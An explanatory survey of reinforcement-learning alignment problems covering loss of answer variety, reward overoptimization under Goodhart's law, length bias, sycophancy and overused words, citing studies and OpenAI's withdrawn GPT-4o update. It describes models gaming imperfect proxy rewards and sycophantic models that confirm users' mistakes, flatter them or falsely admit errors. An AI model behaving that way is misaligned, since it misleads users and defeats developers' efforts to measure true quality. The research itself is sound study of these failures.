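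With MARA, the model learned to give each number about half the time in many runs of the experiment with 1 and 2. Results on open-ended chatbot requests were less clear. Qwen3-1.7B produced an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer per request after GRPO and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. With standard errors around 0.25, only the larger gain is much bigger than the noise. On a separate measure of variety in meaning, MARA did no better than GRPO and scored below the starting model. MARA did lead to higher scores from a reward model not used in training.

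Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by its share of the sampled group. If six of eight samples are "1" and two are "2", and each sample has a reward of 1, the reward becomes 1.33 for each "1" and 4 for each "2". This removes the advantage of being common, but it requires software to recognize when two samples give the same answer. Eight differently worded essays would each have a share of one-eighth and receive no correction unless something grouped them by meaning.

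Some tasks specify how often each answer should appear. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct usually described such distributions correctly but did not sample from them. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The best method that didn't require training removed only 19% of the error across their tests.

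If every sample in a group gets the same reward for how well the group matches the target, every advantage is zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Arabi and colleagues therefore reward each sample separately. They subtract the outcome's frequency among the other samples from its target probability, then double the result. Suppose a fair coin comes up heads in six of eight samples. For each head, five of the other seven samples are heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.71), or −0.43. For each tail, one of the other seven is a tail, so the reward is 0.71. After training, the model's probability of heads for the biased coin fell to 4.1%, which was much closer to the target but still eight times as high.

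Springer and colleagues change supervised fine-tuning instead. They add short descriptions of topic and content to the pretraining documents, so the model learns to write a description before the text. During fine-tuning, they train the model on the answers but not the descriptions, which preserves the variety of subjects learned in pretraining. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the fine-tuned and base models. Developers cannot simply apply the method to a finished model, because it also changes pretraining.

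### When concentration helps and when it costs

If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, cubing and renormalizing them gives 0.77 and 0.23, whether or not both answers are good. Accuracy rises from 60% to 77% if only the more common answer is correct, but falls from 40% to 23% if only the less common one is. Concentration therefore helps with arithmetic or trivia when the model usually gets the answer right and the user needs only one reply.

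Researchers sometimes simulate surveys by describing a person to a model, asking for that person's opinion, and treating the reply as one draw from the views of similar people. The less common answers are part of the result. Jang and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4o on questions from Pew Research Center surveys. When they repeated each question 50 times for the same invented person, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer every time. The combined answers of 100 invented people differed from the real survey results by an average distance of 0.46. Asking the model once for the whole distribution of opinion reduced this distance to 0.22, so much of the missing variety was still available in the model.

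Some simulations need a separate answer from each invented person. Changing the wording and the order of the options between requests reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. It also brought the differences between Democrats and Republicans closer to those in the real surveys, so the added variety was not just noise.

Someone who asks for one story may be happy with the most typical one, but the lack of variety makes the model much less useful to a writer looking for ideas, or to thousands of people making the same request. It also hurts developers when they use models to write training data, or when reinforcement learning depends on an unusual attempt to reach a first correct solution.

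More variety helps only if the reward distinguishes good answers from bad ones. In the railway example, suppose MARA treats any answer with a proxy reward of at least 2.0 as good. Both B, the correct and explained answer, and C, the confident wrong one, qualify. B is the anchor, and because C is rarer than B, MARA raises C's reward from 2.5 to 3.1. At β = 1, B and C then each have a probability of 0.37, and expected true value falls to 0.52, from 0.62 under the ordinary formula.

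## When a higher proxy score stops meaning a better answer

Overoptimization occurs when further training raises the proxy score while true value stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximize it. A proxy can predict true value well at the start of training and poorly later, because training changes which answers the model writes.

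### The railway answers as β falls

As β falls, the reward-tilted distribution gives the rewards more weight and moves further from the base model.

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.320 | 0.137 | 0.285 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.447 | 0.245 | 0.089 | 1.64 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
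| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.005 | 2.12 | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.000 | 2.49 | 0.02 | 2.88 |

As β falls to 1, the main change is that D, the list of quiz questions, loses most of its probability, as it should, because the reward correctly scores it lowest. Between β = 1 and β = 0.5, B gains only 0.03, while C, the confident wrong answer, gains 0.19, mostly taken from A, which is correct but bare. Training in this range mainly selects for the reward's error. C becomes more likely than B at a β of about 0.46, and at β = 0.1 the model gives the wrong year 98% of the time.

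Differentiating the reward-tilted formula shows where the turn comes. If $v$ is true value and $r$ is the proxy reward, then

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[v]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(v, r),$$

where the covariance is over the answers the model gives at that β. It is 0.45 for the base model, 0.05 at β = 1 and −0.13 at β = 0.5. True value peaks where the covariance is zero, at a β of about 0.89 and a divergence of 0.84 nats. Putting $r$ in place of $v$ gives the slope of the expected proxy reward, which is the variance of $r$. A variance is never negative, so the proxy keeps rising and gives no sign that true value has turned.

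Testing the reward model on the base model's outputs would not reveal the problem either, because the covariance on those outputs is clearly positive. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which two ordinary answers each have a probability of 0.49 and a poor one has a probability of 0.02. The reward ranks the two ordinary answers correctly but gives its highest score to the poor one, which becomes common only after training.

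Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every reward is wrong by the same constant, the ranking of answers is still correct and more selection does no harm. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who describe other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on whether training favors the answers that the reward overrates.

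### Measuring the decline with a gold reward

Finding the peak in a real model requires measuring true value repeatedly during training, which is expensive if people do the judging. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judgments with scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. They had it compare pairs of answers and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

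The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the early gains, and $b$ describes how quickly they shrink. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

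Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the gold reward peaks at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning, $a - b\ln d - b = 0$, which gives

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R = b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per reply, and falls to zero at $d = 4$, or 16 nats. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at 7.4 nats and falls to zero at about 55 nats.

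In the experiments, reinforcement learning also needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too small or too large for another. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, and some of that movement may be unrelated to the reward.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gains lasted longer. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement over one, whereas one pass through 8,000 did much better. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

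### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can explain a disappointing gain but not necessarily a decline. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, and the share of the proxy's gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

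If the variances are equal, half the gain in proxy score is also a gain in gold score. More selection therefore still raises the gold score, so this kind of noise cannot cause the gold score to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy could keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops helping.

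C is a different problem because raters have seen answers like it and preferred them. The experiment excludes this kind of mistake, since the gold model both labels the comparisons and defines which answer is better. With enough comparisons, a sufficiently capable proxy would come to agree with the gold model, but more comparisons from the raters would still leave C's score too high. The measured decline therefore does not include any gap between the raters' choices and true value.

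One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows that the gold reward is imperfect. The best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

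The same pattern occurs with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with rubrics, lists of criteria for grading an answer. During training on medical questions, the gold score on a different medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, the gold score had fallen, although the proxy score had risen to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

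### A KL penalty that works like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. A stronger penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping sooner. They caution that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings.

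In the railway example, too, changing β only moves the model along one curve. A β of 0.89 gives the highest point on that curve, where C still has a probability of 0.27. Raising β further would make C less likely but D more likely again, because the penalty limits every departure from the reference model, whether or not it improves the answer.

### The same decline without a separate reward model

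DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak constraint, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results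 support a peak in the win rate but don't establish which formula describes it.

The study also tested two losses that treat the scaled margin $m$ between the chosen and rejected answers differently from DPO. At a margin of 3, the DPO loss is 0.05 and would fall further if the margin grew. The SLiC loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, is already zero, as it is for any margin above 1. The IPO loss, $(m-1)^2$, is 4, so training pushes the margin back down toward 1. IPO overoptimized less than DPO, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. SLiC behaved much like DPO, so removing the benefit of widening the margin past 1 was apparently not enough to prevent overoptimization.

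Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons leave too many possible solutions. Suppose one rater prefers the first of two answers, another prefers the second, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the two remain equally likely, whether each has probability 0.5 or each has 0.005 and the other 0.99 is on an answer that no rater saw. In small simulations, training also moved substantial probability to such unseen answers. The argument doesn't by itself explain why answers first improve, but it shows why a low loss doesn't guarantee good ones. In the experiments, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate well within a given model size.

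### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the results depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence in nats.

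The derivation treats training as a choice among answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean when $m$ is large. A total of $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and they provide no information about any others. If a fraction $p$ of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons tell the model about at most $2pM$ relevant answers on average. This limits the expected gain to

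$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}.$$

The KL limit works similarly. Choosing the best of $s$ random answers uses at most $\ln s$ nats of KL divergence, so a limit of $K$ nats allows a choice among about $e^K$ answers and a gain of up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing $K$ in line with $\ln(pM)$, because a smaller $K$ leaves information unused and a larger one exceeds what the comparisons can support.

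Because of the logarithm, the predicted gain grows slowly as data is added. Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises $\ln M$ from 8.0 to 12.6, and the formula predicts a gain only about 25% larger.

To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of n at which the average gold score under best-of-n peaked. They also tried the exponential weighting from the reward-tilted formula in place of best-of-n.

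A straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in the peaks with accurate labels, and 94.7% to 96.3% with added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. Lines in $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. A line in $\ln M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, and $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was clearly better only for the two larger proxies with accurate labels. It is hard to distinguish $\ln M$ from $\sqrt{\ln M}$ because their graphs have almost the same shape over this range.

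The experiment increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. The results therefore don't show how much extra comparisons on the same prompts would help. The study also used no human preferences and did not train a language model against the proxies.

The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. The proof that the gain is achievable uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. With this proxy, any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward. Raising the KL limit only adds policies to choose from, so the highest achievable expected proxy reward cannot fall, and neither can the expected gold reward of the policy that achieves it.

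Expected gold reward can fall as the proxy score rises only if the proxy doesn't fully adjust for noise. Suppose gold rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward model's raw scores add independent normal noise. One answer has a raw score of 2 and a noise variance of 0.25, so its expected gold reward is 2/1.25, or 1.6. Another has a raw score of 3 and a noise variance of 3, so its expected gold reward is 3/4, or 0.75. An ideal proxy would favor the first answer, but training on raw scores favors the second. If noise is larger for answers that are rare under the reference model, stronger selection on raw scores will pick more of these noisy answers.

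### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

In the railway example, moving most of the probability to C takes a large KL divergence. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the reward's error has a heavy tail, an arbitrarily small divergence can raise the proxy without limit. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of values above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$.

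Suppose the reference model gives a worthless answer with a probability of one in a hundred million, and an error gives it a reward of 10,000. Raising its probability to 0.001 adds 10 to the expected reward. The divergence is

$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999 \ln 0.999 \approx 0.01 \text{ nats}.$$

In the other 99.9% of replies, the model behaves as before, so true value hardly changes. If the error had an exponential tail instead, the worthless answer might have a probability of $e^{-10{,}000}$, and the same gain in reward would require about 10 nats of KL divergence. With a heavy tail, training can favor ever rarer answers with larger errors, so the proxy score rises without limit while the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They prove a similar result for selecting only answers above a high reward threshold, so the problem is not specific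 to KL divergence.

When the reward has a light tail, a small divergence allows only a small change in expected reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that true value can rise without limit as β approaches zero, assuming that true value is unbounded and that it and the error are independent and light-tailed. The railway rewards are bounded and so cannot have a heavy tail, but true value still falls, so light tails alone do not guarantee a good result. The proof does not apply to this example because true value has a maximum of 1 and the error depends on it, being largest for an answer with no value.

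To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, the researchers tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If 1% of replies used the best sequence they found, KL divergence would increase by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02.

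This evidence is reassuring but limited. A sample of 16,000 replies reveals little about an answer with a probability of one in a hundred million, and the distribution of total scores is only indirect evidence of how the errors are distributed. Even if the errors have a heavy tail, training won't necessarily fail catastrophically, because it may find other high-reward policies that do improve the answers. A bounded reward rules out this kind of failure, but a model can still earn the maximum reward for a bad answer.

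### How well the remedies work

Early stopping can avoid most of the decline, but only if developers can tell when to stop. Neither the proxy score nor the DPO loss shows this, so developers need a separate measure that does not share the proxy's errors. A second group of raters who also cannot check the year would prefer C too, and their ratings would keep rising long after true value had begun to fall.

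Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model to the language model's current answers. If the coefficients stay the same and the total distance $d$ is split evenly among $k$ rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gain of $b\,d\ln k$. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding, cited in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but brings smaller gains each time. New comparisons help most with unfamiliar answers and don't correct mistakes that raters make consistently.

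Another proposal is to measure drift differently. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) showed that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalizing changes in how often a system reaches each state. Kwa and colleagues reply that heavy tails cause the same problem when KL divergence is applied to states. The chi-squared divergence, $\sum_i P(i)^2/Q(i) - 1$, penalizes shifts toward rare answers more heavily. In the example with a reward of 10,000, it is about 100. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change in expected reward is at most the square root of this divergence times the reward's standard deviation, so a small divergence gives protection if the variance is finite. But this only limits how much the proxy can change, and would not help much with an answer like C, which is wrong but not especially rare.

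Pessimistic scoring judges a policy by the lowest expected reward it could have if the reward model is wrong by some plausible amount. This can be too cautious. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) propose minimizing the worst possible regret instead. Regret is the gap between a policy's expected reward and that of the best policy under the same set of rewards. On one benchmark, the highest gold reward during training was 1.43 with their method, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with pessimistic scoring. These are peak scores, so they don't measure how well each method prevented a later decline.

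In the railway example, suppose the four rewards could be wrong by a total of 2 points and there is no KL penalty. The worst case for expected reward is that the most likely answer loses 2 points, so worst-case scoring splits the probability evenly between B and C. The regret rule still uses the reward's ranking and gives B a probability of 0.375 and C 0.625. Worst-case scoring does better here because the ranking is wrong. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking was usually informative on their benchmarks and that ignoring it hurt performance.

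Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that their errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, derive a formula that helps explain the limit. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1. One model is then right 84% of the time, and the sum of four independent models' scores is right 98% of the time. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, four models are right 90% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above 92%. Reward models trained on the same raters' choices would probably all prefer C.

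Wang and colleagues' own method works when the model generates an answer. It raises the reference model's probabilities to a power $\gamma$ before applying the reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A power above 1 gives more weight to answers that are already likely under the reference model. In the railway example with β = 0.5, setting $\gamma = 2$ lowers C's probability from 0.43 to 0.19 and raises expected true value from 0.55 to 0.75, which is higher than any β achieves with $\gamma = 1$. This works because C is rare under the reference model. If the wrong year were a common misconception, the same setting would make it more likely. The formula also has the same form as typicality bias, so it can reduce variety too.

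The researchers chose the weights using 200 questions with known answers. In a test on science questions with pictures, they paired a model with artificial reward models of varying accuracy. Combining the two generally worked at least as well as using either alone. When the reward model was right less than 40% of the time, about the rate for random guessing, the best weight on it was negative because a high score was evidence that an answer was wrong.

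They also combined the scores of four small language models to choose among answers to GSM8K problems. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the answers, accuracy rose from 43.7% with ordinary sampling to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the most accurate form of best-of-n. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.3%, about the same as best-of-n's 84.5%. The method therefore helped most when the model writing the answers was weak. It also requires questions with reliable answers, so before using it for questions like the railway one, somebody would have to look up the dates that the raters could not check.

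## Length, flattery and favoured words

Fine-tuned models tend to write long answers, agree too readily and overuse certain words. Users soon recognize these habits, which can come from errors in the reward. A longer explanation may be clearer, and the user may be correct, but when training rewards length, agreement or particular words in themselves, the model also produces them where they don't help.

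### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and automatically generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

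To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Suppose short answers have an average reward of 0 and long ones 1. Training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80% and adds 0.1 to the reward of both kinds. The average reward then rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and 0.1 of that 0.7 gain, or 14%, comes from improvements other than length. In the experiments, the share of the gain not due to length was 2.0% on WebGPT, 27.2% in the dialogues and 53.4% on Stack Exchange.

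The raters' preference for length was much weaker. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack Exchange and 63.1% in the dialogues. Yet among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that the ones they learned confidently were mostly those the longer answer had won.

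A small β can magnify even a mild preference among raters. A win rate of 55.7% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23. If every longer answer had that advantage, the model's odds of producing a longer answer rather than a shorter one would rise 9.9-fold at β = 0.1.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with those from the supervised fine-tuned model. The last column shows the results when the researchers skipped the training and picked the longest of eight samples.

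| Dataset | Win rate with learned reward | With length reward | With longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Dialogues | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The simulated raters may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the table. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight samples produced answers averaging 141 tokens and brought no improvement, while the model trained on the length formula won more often with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

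A longer answer is better when the extra text adds something useful, such as a reason, a missing step or an exception. In the railway example, B's explanation raises true value from A's 0.8 to 1.0. C is also longer than A, but its detail only makes a wrong year more convincing, and a reward for length would favor it as much as B. The 2.0% figure for WebGPT means that reward model scores hardly improved among answers of similar length, which doesn't show that the other 98% of the improvement was worthless.

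Length-controlled evaluation compares models as if their answers were equally long, either by matching answers of similar length, as the 20-token bands do, or by statistical adjustment. This prevents a model from winning by padding its answers. It also removes credit for extra text that is useful, because strict matching would never compare B with A. A fair evaluation still needs someone to judge whether the extra text was worth reading.

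Changing the preference data can help more than changing the optimizer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange data so that longer answers had no overall advantage, the trained model's answers averaged only 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. But balancing the WebGPT data in the same way left the reward model barely better than chance, at 52.6% accuracy. In the dialogue data, reward and length still had a correlation of 0.62.

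In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (2026), Kim, Oh and Lee still describe reward models as often scoring verbosity as quality, and propose adding artificial pairs of answers that separate the two. A uniform length penalty would be a poor substitute, since Cao and colleagues found that longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another.

### Agreement with the user

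Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by confirming a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

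To see whether raters encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers.

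A second test checked whether the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement with the user above truth. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the model scored a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that persuasively agreed with the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

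Crowd workers also generally preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. Flattery cannot explain their errors, because they did not hold the mistaken beliefs. They had no internet access and sometimes could not tell which reply was right, just as the raters in the railway example cannot check the year. The replies that agreed with the misconceptions were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 samples. The test therefore measures how well raters resist a convincing falsehood, but gives little information about how often they meet one.

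Best-of-n selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but reinforcement learning against it increased both biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' errors. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed. The same reward model selected more truthful answers when Sharma and colleagues put an explicit request for truth before the conversation, so it could evidently distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

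### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the user ratings probably made the shift worse, because such ratings can favor agreeable replies.

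Adding a new reward can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a new user-feedback reward scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the new reward has 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.5 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5). If it has more than 40%, the flattering answer leads.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The user test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding errors in that data.

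OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This addresses a weakness of instant ratings, because a user may need weeks to find out whether advice was good. Neither account separates the effect of the thumbs-up reward from that of the other changes, so it remains uncertain how much the reward contributed.

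### Newer measurements of agreement

Many measures of sycophancy count all agreement, though agreeing with a correct user is helpful. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore also judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, scored answers from three preference datasets, including Community Alignment, the five-country dataset described earlier, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own messages.

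| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won 14 to 15 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data. But for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

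These results weaken the claim that raters generally reward flattery, but they also show that raters in some datasets prefer it where it does harm. Even from the cases where preferring agreement was mostly reasonable, a reward model might learn to favour agreement in general. The study did not train a model on the three datasets to test this.

The study tested whether the instructions given to AI judges could also make models more sycophantic. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO, small Llama models trained with criteria for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite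 criteria.

All 20 values had effects in the same direction, but the researchers had chosen values likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Another 20, chosen at random, had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial training.

Fine-tuned models can become more sycophantic when they have information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while another person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Rates without a profile ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, so the severity of the problem varies widely among fine-tuned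 models.

### Words that raters may prefer

In the early 2020s, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" suddenly became more common in scientific abstracts. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words whose use had risen sharply without an obvious explanation and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors. The words were much rarer in the ordinary text the researchers searched, which made pretraining an unlikely source. Their experiment on whether people preferred the words was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of "delve".

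Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a two-part design. First, they had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the tuned model's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, though the base figure reflects only one or two occurrences, so the ratio is imprecise. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

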